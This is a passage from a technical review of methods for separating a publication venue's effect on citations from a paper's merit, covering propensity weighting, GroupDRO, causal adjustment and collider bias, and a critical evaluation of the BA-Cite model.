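Selection by editors also violates the assumption as Makar and colleagues state it, because merit then affects venue. This violation is less serious, since the weights still work if papers of a given merit and venue have the same kind of text however strictly journals select. The method is therefore better suited to predicting merit than to predicting citations, provided that the experts who rate merit cannot see the journal.

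### Correcting for papers that nobody saw

Recommender systems use propensities to correct for missing observations. Schnabel and colleagues (2016) showed how to evaluate a recommender from ratings that users chose to give. Each rating is weighted by one over the probability of observing it. Joachims and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to search results. If people look at the first result 80% of the time and the fifth 20% of the time, a click on the first counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 clicks and a click on the fifth counts as 1/0.2 = 5.

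*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to citations. In its example, a machine-learning researcher sees 90% of the papers in machine learning and 60% of those in physics, and cites 80% of the papers seen in either field. For every 100 papers in each field, the data contain 72 citations to machine learning and 48 to physics. An uncorrected model scores the physics papers as less relevant, but dividing each count by the field's exposure (0.9 or 0.6) gives 80 in both fields.

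The papers without citations need a correction too. Of the 52 uncited physics papers, the researcher would have rejected 20 and never saw the other 32. The model cannot tell which are which, so each one counts as 20/52 = 0.38 of an irrelevant paper. In general, if π is the probability of seeing a paper and r the probability of citing it once seen, an uncited paper gets the weight

(1 − r) / (1 − πr)

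Nobody records which papers a researcher has seen, so the model has to estimate π and r together. Only their product can be estimated directly from citation data. A product of 0.48 could mean that researchers see 60% of the papers and cite 80% of those, or that they see 80% and cite 60% of those. Gupta and colleagues separate the two by assuming that exposure depends only on the fields of the citing and cited papers, and relevance only on their text. Under their simplifying assumptions, even an inexact estimate of exposure can reduce the bias. If the true exposure is 0.6, any estimate between 0.43 and 1 does so.

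Gupta and colleagues had no real exposure data, so they simulated exposure and citations for 41,600 real papers. An uncorrected model had an AUC of 0.84 for finding the truly relevant papers, and models corrected for exposure reached 0.93 to 0.96. This test was favourable because the simulation followed the same assumptions as the models. On two real citation networks, with 2.4 million and 1.3 million papers, the corrected models predicted the recorded citations about as well as the uncorrected one, and their correct recommendations came from slightly more varied fields. Nobody can check how many of the uncited papers the models recommended were also relevant.

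Exposure matters more when a recommender learns from citations that it helped to produce. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which 60 of 100 recommendations go to papers in the researcher's own field, each with an 80% chance of being cited, and 40 go to papers in another field, each with a 40% chance. The system records 48 citations in the researcher's own field and 16 in the other, so it gives the researcher's own field 75% of the recommendations in the next round. In their simulations, the share from the researcher's own field kept rising without the correction and remained stable with it.

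The same approach could treat a journal's readership as exposure. This would suit citations better than making venue and outcome independent, because it targets one way venue affects citations. But separating exposure from relevance would be harder. Authors tend to send their best work to widely read journals, and the text can reveal the journal, so the model could attribute the effect of merit to exposure or the reverse. Download data could help because they measure readership more directly. Even a perfect correction for readership would leave in place any preference for citing papers in famous journals over equally suitable papers elsewhere.

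### Estimating the effect of an attribute

IPW can also estimate how much an attribute changes an outcome, without training a predictor. In *Causal Analysis of Author Demographics in Academic Peer Review*, Oyshi, Nkhata and Gauch (2026) used it on 530 papers from three conferences on human-computer interaction. They used the highest h-index among a paper's authors and the prestige of their institution to estimate the probability that the paper's author belonged to a given group. If that probability is 0.3, a paper by an author from the group gets a weight of 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3, and a paper by anyone else gets 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' weighted average outcomes.

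The weighting made the groups comparable on the recorded variables. The shares of Global South and Global North authors who were from top-ranked institutions differed by 0.70 standard deviations before weighting and by 0.01 afterwards. On a three-point scale, Oyshi and colleagues report disadvantages of 0.42 points for authors from racial minorities, 0.25 for women and 0.57 for authors in the Global South.

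These figures are not reliable evidence of bias in peer review. Oyshi and colleagues had no review outcomes, so they used the conference's prestige instead. They gave papers from CHI, the most prestigious of the three conferences, a score of 3, those from DIS a 2, and those from IUI a 1. They labelled the IUI papers "rejected", although IUI had accepted and published them. The three conferences also cover different topics, so a difference in score may only mean that authors from different groups work on different subjects. Oyshi and colleagues also report their results inconsistently. In one passage they give the effect for women as 0.527 instead of 0.25 and call the effect of country negligible, though elsewhere it is the largest of the three effects.

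Weighting can also balance the wrong variables. In the study's causal graph, an author's demographic attributes affect their institution, which affects acceptance. Institution is then a mediator, so balancing it removes part of the effect the study set out to measure. Choosing which variables to balance requires a causal argument, which weighting doesn't provide.

### GroupDRO as adaptive weighting

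Fixed weights depend on how many papers a group contains, not on how well the model predicts them. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) adjusts the weights during training to reduce the worst-group error. In the version by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the objective is

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for its average loss in group g. The training procedure gives each group a weight q_g, with all the weights adding up to 1, and alternates between two updates:

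q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g), divided by the sum over all groups
θ ← θ − step size · Σ q_g · (gradient of L_g)

Suppose the four groups in the citation example start with equal weights, and η is 0.5. One update of the weights, with invented losses, gives:

| Group | Loss | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top venue, highly cited | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Top venue, little cited | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
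| Other venue, highly cited | 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Other venue, little cited | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The two rare groups are the same size, so fixed weighting gives them the same weight. GroupDRO gives more weight to highly cited papers outside top venues, because the model does worst on them. In practice η is much smaller, so the weights change gradually over thousands of updates.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on three benchmarks. In Waterbirds, most birds appear against their usual background. In CelebA, the model has to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men in the data. In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. The accuracy in the worst group was:

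| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

GroupDRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points below that of ordinary training. Fixed weights failed on MultiNLI, apparently because they emphasized a rare group too much and the others too little.

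GroupDRO may work less well for citations than for these benchmarks. A bird's species is clear in principle, so a high loss in one group suggests that the model can still improve there. But a paper may fail to attract citations through bad luck. If luck matters more in one venue tier than in others, that tier will still have the highest loss however good the model is, and GroupDRO will keep increasing its weight. Lu and colleagues' BA-Cite faces this risk because it uses GroupDRO with venue tiers as groups.

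### Why weights lose influence in large networks

If a network predicts every training example perfectly, each error is zero, and multiplying it by 0.625 or 2.5 makes no difference. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, examined what happens as a network approaches this state. They trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the effect had disappeared.

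By then, networks trained with different weights gave a new image the same label 82% of the time on average. Networks that differed only in their random starting values did so 78% of the time, so even very unequal weights changed the labels no more than the starting values did. The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton trained a language model to recognise paraphrases.

This is probably because cross-entropy training ends up maximising the margin, and the boundary with the largest margin depends on where the examples lie, not on how heavily each is weighted. Researchers had proved this only for linear networks, but Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in ordinary ones. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of it.

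A penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not. The effect of a given weight, such as 2.5, therefore depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty.

GroupDRO has the same weakness. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on CelebA until they fitted the training data perfectly, ordinary training and GroupDRO both gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training only 37.8%.

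The problem is probably milder for citation models. Citation counts vary so much by chance that a sensible modeller stops training long before the model fits every paper. But a large network trained on a few thousand papers could still memorise them, including the rare ones with the highest weights.

### Balancing and retraining the last layer

Simpler methods often work almost as well as GroupDRO. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared several such methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, where the model has to detect toxic online comments. One discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. In the table of 1,000 papers, this would leave 100 in each group.

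| Method | Needs group labels for training | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% |
| Sampling classes equally | No | 76.2% |
| Sampling groups equally | Yes | 78.4% |
| Discarding examples to equalise groups | Yes | 78.8% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 80.5% |

Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, treats its mistakes as the examples that contradict the shortcut, and trains a second model on data where those examples appear more often. GroupDRO's advantage over discarding examples came almost entirely from MultiNLI, where it led by 9 points. Discarding examples was about seven times as fast.

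*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help when the data contain many extreme values and the classifier maximises its margin. A likely reason is that a larger group contains more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller groups. Discarding examples also changes where the training points lie, so its effect need not fade as the effect of weights does. However, cutting every group to the size of the smallest can remove most of the data. With groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 papers, only 40 papers would remain.

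Group labels mattered even more for choosing a model's settings than for training it. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, every method lost between 10 and 24 points. Citation modellers can form groups from the recorded venue, whereas someone has to label the background of each photograph by hand. But some databases lack the venue for many papers.

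Another option is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko (2022) proposed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. DFR keeps the features that an ordinary trained network has learned and retrains only the last layer, which determines how much each feature counts, on a small data set without the misleading correlation. As *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains, this assumes that ordinary training already learns the useful features well. A citation modeller could take a network trained on all 1,000 papers and retrain its last layer on 100 new papers from each of the four groups.

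The assumption can fail because networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. When they retrained a classifier on features from all layers, worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several benchmarks. Retraining the classifier on either set of features cannot recover a feature that the network never learned, so a model whose text features were affected by gradient starvation would need more extensive retraining.

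### Methods that need no group labels

Unlike venue, shortcuts such as a writing style associated with famous laboratories are hard to label. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) try to find such shortcuts from a model's mistakes. If a model predicts the same class for examples from different classes, it is right about some and wrong about others, and a feature they share may have misled it.

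ShortcutProbe starts with held-out examples on which the model is most confident, some of them with low losses and some with high ones. It then searches the model's representation for a few directions that examples from different classes share and that are enough on their own to produce the model's prediction. It treats these directions as shortcuts. Finally, it retrains the last layer to minimise

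(loss on the full representations) / (loss on the shortcut directions)

The ratio falls when the model predicts well from the full representation but badly from the shortcut alone.

Zheng and colleagues compared ShortcutProbe with other methods, all without group labels. The CheXpert benchmark consists of chest X-rays, with groups defined by race and sex. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | DFR | ShortcutProbe |
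|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 40.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert | 22.0% | 60.4% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.0% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments | 58.5% | 68.3% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

ShortcutProbe had the highest score on every benchmark, but the comparison understates what DFR can do when group labels are available, because DFR normally balances the groups and here could balance only the classes. On CheXpert, ShortcutProbe's average accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 90.8% for ordinary training, a much larger drop than on the other benchmarks. ShortcutProbe also improved results when Zheng and colleagues replaced the directions it had found with random ones, so only part of the gain comes from identifying the shortcut correctly.

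Citation data would make the shortcut harder to identify. Suppose two papers are equally original and the model confidently predicts many citations for both, but one receives few because a rival group published first. Because the predictions match but the outcomes differ, ShortcutProbe could wrongly identify originality as the shortcut. If the venue is recorded, a modeller can avoid this error by specifying venue as the feature the model should stop using.

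## Can a causal model separate the effect of venue from the merit of the paper?

A causal model can separate the effect of venue from the merit of the paper only if it includes a good measure of merit or of the route through which venue brings citations. Citation databases rarely contain either. BA-Cite, which Lu and colleagues built for new papers, is designed to estimate this route. It had lower errors than the models they compared it with, but its predictions still depend on venue, and nobody has tested it on venues whose standing changed.

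### Two questions about one paper

A forecast estimates how many citations a paper will get in its actual venue. A same-venue estimate gives the number it would get if every paper had the same venue. In symbols:

forecast = E[citations | paper, venue = v]
same-venue estimate = E[citations | paper, do(venue = v₀)]

E is the average over papers like this one. The forecast describes papers that editors actually placed in venue v. The "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone places the paper in venue v₀ regardless of its merits.

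Suppose a top venue triples a paper's citations. Paper A appears there and will get 30 citations, while paper B appears in a minor venue and will get 12. If both were in the minor venue, A would get 10 and B would still get 12. A forecast of actual citations therefore ranks A first, while an estimate that assumes the same venue for both ranks B first. The same-venue estimate is usually closer to merit, but it isn't a pure measure, because a fashionable topic or a famous author can bring citations in any venue.

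### Back-door adjustment

One way to estimate the effect of venue is to compare papers that are alike in everything that influences both venue and citations. In this invented set of 800 papers, topic is the only such influence:

| Topic | Venue | Papers | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashionable | Top | 300 | 30 |
| Fashionable | Other | 100 | 20 |
| Unfashionable | Top | 100 | 15 |
| Unfashionable | Other | 300 | 5 |

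Papers in the top venue average 26.25 citations and the others 8.75, a difference of 17.5. Within each topic, however, the difference is only 10. Back-door adjustment averages the figures for each topic according to the topic's share of all the papers:

average citations if every paper were in venue v = Σ (share of topic z) × (average citations for topic z in venue v)

This gives 22.5 for the top venue and 12.5 for the other. The effect of venue is therefore 10 citations, and the remaining 7.5 came from the mix of topics.

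A back-door path from venue to citations starts with an arrow pointing into venue, as in venue ← topic → citations. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, explain that a path carries a correlation if every variable along it is a confounder or a mediator, and that controlling for any one of these blocks the path. A collider, which is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, blocks the path unless the analyst controls for it.

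The adjustment is valid if the control variables close every back-door path, none of them is an effect of venue, and every venue publishes papers on every topic. Merit creates a back-door path (venue ← merit → citations), but no database records it. Text features measure merit only roughly, so controlling for them closes the path only partly, and the estimated effect of venue still includes some selection by editors.

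*DeSCoVeR* (Rajanala, Pal and colleagues, 2022) applies the back-door criterion to papers' titles and abstracts, but its goal is to recommend a venue to authors, so it doesn't estimate how many citations a venue adds.

### Adjustment through a mediator

If merit is unknown, an analyst can instead measure a mediator, such as the number of readers. The front-door criterion sets out when this works. *Directed Acyclic Graphs*, a textbook chapter, illustrates it with tar as the mediator between smoking and cancer. For venue, the method multiplies the effect of venue on readers by the effect of readers on citations.

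Suppose a paper's venue score equals its merit plus noise, each with a variance of 1, and

readers = 2 × venue + noise of variance 0.5
citations = 3 × readers + 4 × merit

One point of venue prestige brings 2 readers and each reader brings 3 citations (in suitable units), so the true effect of venue is 6. A plain regression of citations on venue gives 8, because papers in better venues also have more merit. The front-door method regresses readers on venue, which gives 2, and then regresses citations on both readers and venue, which gives readers a coefficient of 3. Multiplying the two coefficients gives the correct effect of 6.

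The regression for citations must include venue, which absorbs the influence of merit. Without venue, the weight on readers would be 3.94 and the estimated effect would be 7.9, almost as wrong as the plain regression's estimate.

The method assumes, first, that venue affects citations only through readers. Second, it assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both venue and readers, or both readers and citations once venue is known. The first assumption fails if researchers also prefer to cite papers from famous journals. Merit probably breaks the second, since colleagues share good papers with each other wherever they are published. If each point of merit also brought one reader directly, the two regressions would give 2.5 and 5. Their product is 12.5, which is more than twice the true effect and further from it than the 9.5 from a plain regression.

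Analysts sometimes want only the direct effect of venue, the part that doesn't pass through any mediator. Traag and Waltman point out that the direct effect depends on how detailed the graph is. If a graph has only an arrow from venue to citations, adding readers as a mediator makes some or all of the direct effect indirect, while the total effect stays the same.

### Counterfactual subtraction

People click on popular items in a recommender system partly because the items are popular. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020) try to subtract this effect in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System*. Their causal graph has a direct arrow from the item to the click, which they interpret as the effect of popularity, and an indirect path through the match between the item and the user's taste.

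Their method, MACR, adds two small networks to an ordinary recommender. One scores the item without looking at the user, and the other scores the user without looking at the item. Training fits all three parts to recorded clicks through the product

match × item popularity × user activity

To make recommendations, MACR subtracts what the product would be if the match had a neutral value c:

(match − c) × item popularity × user activity

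For a user with an activity of 1, and with c = 2, three invented items would score as follows:

| Item | Match | Popularity | Score before subtraction | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| C | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Subtraction moves B ahead of A, which matches the user's taste less well than B does. But C still ranks above B, even though both match equally well, because popularity still multiplies the score. For items with a match below c, popularity lowers the score. The formula therefore reduces the influence of popularity without removing it. In a citation model that adds the contributions of text and venue on a logarithmic scale, subtraction would cancel venue exactly and give the same result as holding venue constant at prediction.

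Wei and colleagues tested MACR on five data sets. They sampled the test clicks so that every item was equally likely to appear, because a recommender could otherwise do well by suggesting popular items. The hit ratio measures how often a user's top 20 recommendations include an item from the test data.

| Data set | Matrix factorisation | With inverse-propensity weighting | With MACR |
|---|---|---|---|
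| Adressa (news) | 0.111 | 0.128 | 0.140 |
| Globo (news) | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.112 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.140 |
| Yelp | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.135 |
| Gowalla | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.252 |

The improvements are large, and most of them on Adressa came from the network for item popularity. The hit ratio fell to 0.116 without it, compared with 0.137 without the network for user activity. However, a test in which popular and unpopular items appear equally often favours any method that recommends fewer popular items, even when those items are popular because they are good.

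Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore other causes of clicks, such as an item's quality. Ignoring quality would be a problem for papers, because editors select for merit. A network that predicts citations from venue alone would also pick up some of that merit, and subtracting its output would remove it. The constant c also needs tuning. For one version of MACR, results on Adressa improved until c reached about 29 and then got worse. An online shop can find the best value by sampling its clicks evenly across items, but a citation modeller can't observe the citations a paper would have received in another venue.

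### False correlations within a venue

Comparing papers only with others from the same venue seems to avoid these difficulties, since papers that share a venue can't differ because of it. But venue is a collider if both merit and the authors' reputation help a paper get accepted:

merit → venue ← reputation

Suppose that among 400 papers, merit and reputation are unrelated. A top journal accepts 90% of the strong papers by well-known authors, 50% of the strong papers by unknown authors, 50% of the weak papers by well-known authors and 10% of the weak papers by unknown authors. A minor journal publishes the rest.

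| Journal | Authors | Strong papers | Weak papers | Share that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Well known | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Top | Unknown | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Minor | Well known | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Minor | Unknown | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Both | Well known | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both | Unknown | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Unknown authors needed stronger papers to get into the top journal, so their papers there are better on average. Their papers are also better on average in the minor journal, which published half of the strong papers by unknown authors but only a tenth of those by well-known authors. If every strong paper gets 20 citations and every weak one gets 5, papers by unknown authors average about 3 more citations in each journal, even though reputation has no effect on citations.

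A model that uses venue and reputation would therefore give reputation a negative weight. This weight is useful in a forecast, because once the venue is known, reputation is a sign of a weaker paper. But it would distort an estimate of how papers would do in the same venue. Holding venue constant at prediction would not remove the weight, so well-known authors' papers would score about 3 citations too low.

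Ranking papers within a journal is only one way to make this mistake. Traag and Waltman note that an analyst also conditions on a variable by including it in a regression, analysing subsets separately or normalising, such as by dividing citations by a journal's average. They also describe a dilemma that closely fits venue. Reputation affects citations partly through venue, so an analyst has to control for venue to find reputation's direct effect. But controlling for venue creates a false link between reputation and merit. If merit is unobserved, the estimate of the direct effect is wrong whether or not the analyst controls for venue.

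Selection bias can enter the data before any analysis starts. A 2020 study of mentorship reported that researchers with women as mentors had less citation impact, but its data included only people who had remained active in research. Traag and Waltman showed in *The causal intricacies of studying gender bias in science* how this selection could produce the result even if mentors had no effect on citations. If women are less likely to stay in research when their mentor is a man, the women with male mentors who do stay will tend to be more talented. The journal later retracted the mentorship study after wider criticism.

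Most citation data sets are also selected, because they contain only published papers. *Might Open Data lower research reproducibility?* (Klebel and Traag, 2024) presents a hypothetical model in which sharing data improves reproducibility. In this model, analysing only published papers makes data sharing appear to reduce reproducibility, and controlling for the rigour of the research restores the correct sign.

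Research on favouritism uses the same pattern as evidence. Daily Nous' *Do Journals Favor Affiliated Authors?* describes a study of four international relations journals from 1995 to 2010. Compared with other authors, those from a journal's own institution received 9 to 19 fewer citations when they published there than when they published in an unaffiliated journal. This would happen if the journal accepted weaker papers from its own institution. *Towards a Sociology of Sociology* (2026) similarly looks for universities whose graduates publish often in top journals but are cited less than others in the same journal and year. This inference is valid only if citations measure merit equally well for both groups. If fame itself attracts citations, it can hide the favouritism.

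The distortion can also make a real effect look smaller. *Beyond Content* (2025) found that papers at top AI conferences tend to be cited more if they have a co-author who is central in the collaboration network. If having such a co-author also helps papers get accepted, the relationship among accepted papers understates how much it helps with citations.

### How BA-Cite works

BA-Cite treats early exposure, meaning the attention a paper gets soon after publication, as the mediator between venue and citations. It starts by extracting six features:

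| Feature | Basis | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Author reputation | Publications, citations and institution, scored separately for the first author, the last author and the others | 1 to 5 |
| Venue prestige | Two published rankings | 1 to 5 |
| Reproducibility | A link to a repository with code or data | 0 or 1 |
| Collaboration | Team size and the variety of institutions and countries | 1 to 5 |
| Topic popularity | Number of papers in the previous year with the same keywords, averaged over the keywords | Count |
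| Text quality | A language model's comparison of the title and abstract with award-winning papers | 1 to 5 |

Lu and colleagues attach these features to a graph that links papers, authors, venues and topics. A graph neural network then computes a representation of each paper from its own features and those of its neighbours. Two further networks make the prediction:

stage A: exposure estimate = g(representation with venue, all features)
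stage B: predicted citations = f(representation without venue, features except venue, exposure estimate)

For stage B, the software also deletes the venue nodes and their links from the graph. Venue should then affect the prediction only along the path venue → exposure → citations. That path conflicts with the paper's claim that venue is not a true determinant of citations, because it makes venue an indirect cause of them.

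BA-Cite trains with several objectives. The main one is GroupDRO, which shifts weight to whichever of two venue tiers, high or low, has the larger error. BA-Cite's version subtracts the average error from each tier's error and divides by the standard deviation across tiers. With only two tiers, the result is almost exactly +1 for the worse tier and −1 for the better one, regardless of the size of the gap. With the step size of 0.1, a tier that stays slightly worse would go from a weight of 0.5 to the maximum of 0.9 in 11 updates.

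It is also unclear how many papers each tier contains, because Lu and colleagues set the boundary at a prestige of 0.8 without explaining how this relates to the 1-to-5 score. About 64% of the papers are in tier 4 and only 2% to 7% in tier 5, so the size of the high tier depends mostly on whether it includes tier 4.

Two penalties concern reproducibility and text quality. For each paper, the software raises one of these features, recalculates the exposure estimate, and records the change Δ in predicted citations:

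monotonicity penalty = average of max(0, −Δ), counting only papers that score low on the feature
smoothness penalty = average of Δ²

If adding code to a paper changed its prediction by 0.3 in either direction, that paper would contribute 0.09 to the smoothness penalty. It would also contribute 0.3 to the monotonicity penalty if the prediction fell, but nothing if it rose. The monotonicity penalty imposes the assumption that better text and available code never reduce citations. The smoothness penalty pushes the effects of text and code towards zero, even when they are real. This discourages the model from using two of the implicit factors the system is supposed to emphasise, and no matching penalty applies to venue.

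Finally, an adversarial term with a small weight of 0.05 penalises any information about venue that a discriminator can find in the inputs to stage B. Those inputs include the exposure estimate, which is supposed to carry the effect of venue, so the term works against the two-stage design.

### Results on AMiner and OpenAlex

Lu and colleagues tested BA-Cite on computer-science papers from two databases, AMiner and OpenAlex. They drew three samples from each database and trained the model five times on each sample. Each sample had 10,000 training papers from 2010 to 2018, 1,000 papers from 2019 for choosing when to stop training, and 1,000 test papers from 2020. The table compares BA-Cite with the best of about ten other models on each measure. Better predictions have a higher NDCG and lower values on the two error measures.

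| Database | Measure | Best other model | BA-Cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMiner | MALE | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| AMiner | RMSLE | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| AMiner | NDCG@10 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| AMiner | NDCG@20 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| OpenAlex | MALE | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| OpenAlex | RMSLE | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| OpenAlex | NDCG@10 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| OpenAlex | NDCG@20 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

A MALE of 0.67 means that predictions are typically off by a factor of about two. On OpenAlex, the paper's text gives reductions of 20.3% in MALE and 20.1% in RMSLE, but its table implies (0.87 − 0.67)/0.87 = 23.0% and (1.12 − 0.92)/1.12 = 17.9%. Rounding can't explain either difference. The two mistakes nearly cancel, so the headline figure of about 13% across both databases is still right. The headline gain of 5.5% in NDCG is an average increase of 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1.

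The model's advantage on AMiner is small. Its NDCG@10 is 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and it leads the best other model by 0.02. Lu and colleagues report that all the improvements are statistically significant in paired tests, but the 15 runs for each database used only three different test samples, so they are not 15 independent results.

Several features of the data make the results hard to apply to ordinary forecasting:

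- The OpenAlex papers average about 440 citations, compared with about 48 for AMiner. The sampling evidently favoured highly cited papers, although one aim of BA-Cite is to predict lowly cited papers better.
- A forecaster in 2020 could not have trained on papers from 2018, because their five-year citation counts were not complete until 2023. Papers with complete counts would have been from about 2014 or earlier, which leaves more time for the standing of venues to change.
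- The author scores use citation totals, and the paper gives no cut-off date for them, so they may include citations to the test papers.

Any leaked information would have helped several of the other models too, since they received the same features.

To measure what each part contributes, Lu and colleagues removed the parts one at a time:

| Version | AMiner MALE | AMiner NDCG@10 | OpenAlex MALE | OpenAlex NDCG@10 |
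|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BA-Cite | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Without the extracted features | 0.86 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 0.07 |
| Without the two stages | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Without the two penalties | 0.78 | 0.14 | 1.21 | 0.18 |
| Without GroupDRO | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The two causal stages clearly help on OpenAlex. On AMiner, removing them slightly lowers the error but worsens the ranking. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a weaker link between venue and citations in AMiner, where the extra stage adds noise and has little bias to correct.

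The extracted features matter most for the average error, which fits their intended role but would also fit leakage through the author totals. The GroupDRO result is surprising because the method usually gives up some average accuracy to help the worst group, but here removing it makes the average error worse as well. An NDCG@10 of 0.01 means the ten papers ranked highest got almost no citations compared with the ten most cited papers. Different weights for two venue tiers seem unlikely to have so large an effect, and unstable training is another possible explanation.

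The appendix cites the table as evidence that the adversarial term and the objective that calibrates exposure both help, but the table has no row for either. These results don't show whether hiding venue from stage B improves the predictions.

### How venue gets back into the prediction

Stage B receives the exposure estimate together with most of the features that went into it. Suppose stage A learned the rule

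exposure estimate = 0.6 × venue + 0.4 × author reputation

If a paper has an estimate of 3.8 and an author score of 2, stage B can recover the venue score as (3.8 − 0.8)/0.6 = 5. Recovery would be less exact in the real networks, because they are more complicated and stage A also uses a representation that stage B doesn't receive. But both stages are trained together to predict citations, which encourages stage A to pass on whatever venue information it has.

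Lu and colleagues support the two-stage design with an inequality about information, but they state no conditions for it, and it doesn't hold in general. A prediction based only on the exposure estimate could not contain more information about venue than the estimate does, but Stage B also uses other features. In the example, these features turn a partial clue to venue into a complete one. Author reputation and topic are also clues to venue by themselves.

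The description of the graph is also inconsistent. According to the text, stage B uses a representation computed without venue, but the penalty equations use the same symbol for the representation in both stages. If the software shares one representation, stage B receives venue information directly.

The weakest point is the exposure estimate. The paper doesn't specify what data, such as downloads or page views, would show a paper's true exposure. The only objective specific to exposure compares the overall distribution of the estimates with an "empirical exposure distribution" that the paper doesn't define. The estimates could match that distribution and still be wrong for individual papers. If half of all papers had high exposure, a model could assign high exposure to the wrong half and still match perfectly. The other training signal comes from citations, so the estimate may be little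 more than a summary of whatever helps predict them.

Measuring exposure would not be enough to isolate the effect of venue either. In the front-door example, the regression for citations had to include venue, and leaving it out raised the estimate from 6 to 7.9. BA-Cite deliberately leaves venue out of stage B, so the weight on exposure can include some of the merit that editors selected for.

Even a perfect version of BA-Cite would produce a forecast that includes the effect of venue, because venue still affects citations through exposure. To estimate how papers would compare at the same venue, a user would have to give every paper the same venue in stage A and recalculate its exposure. Lu and colleagues do this kind of recalculation for reproducibility and text quality but don't report it for venue.

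### Robustness and follow-up

Lu and colleagues claim that BA-Cite is robust when the data change, but they tested this with papers from the same database and year, and the link between venue and citations was the same as in the main test. They split the AMiner papers into those with few citations and those with many, and BA-Cite did best of the three models on both groups. They did not hold out any venues or report separate errors for the two venue tiers, which are the groups GroupDRO is meant to protect.

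Splitting papers by their citations is also a poor way to look for bias. A paper can end up in the highly cited group through merit or luck, and no model can predict the luck. Even the best possible model would therefore tend to predict too few citations for highly cited papers and too many for rarely cited ones.

No replication or follow-up appears to have come out by December 2026. The paper dates from October 2025, and Lu and colleagues' February 2026 revision still has placeholder text in place of the conference name. They link to their code, so others could run the missing comparisons.

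### Forecasting attention and comparing merit

Someone who wants to forecast attention has no reason to remove venue as long as its link with citations is stable. *Regression adjustment*, a tutorial on causal methods, notes that including a collider can also improve a purely predictive model, even though it would bias an estimate of a causal effect. BA-Cite fits forecasting best because it keeps the effect of venue and its main results are forecasts.

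*KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), a system for finding promising new papers, openly uses author reputation. In the months held out for testing, 301 papers had an author the system had matched to its records. Of these, 22.6% were among the early citation successes, compared with 11.5% of similar papers without such an author. But the 301 papers included only 68 of the 790 successes, so a reader who followed only established authors would have missed more than nine in ten. The system therefore uses author credit only to reorder papers that are already relevant, and its designers chose the form of that credit under a constraint that protects newcomers.

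A funder or hiring committee that wants to compare merit needs a different design. If experts have rated some of the papers without seeing the journal, the modeller can train a model on those ratings and the text, leaving out venue. If only citations are available, the modeller has to estimate how much each venue adds to them, for example with Traag's journal multipliers, and then predict what remains. Comparing papers within a field and period, as Tong and colleagues do, is safer than comparing them within a venue, because editors' decisions don't determine a paper's field. But Tong and colleagues' models still learn from citations that include the journals' effect.

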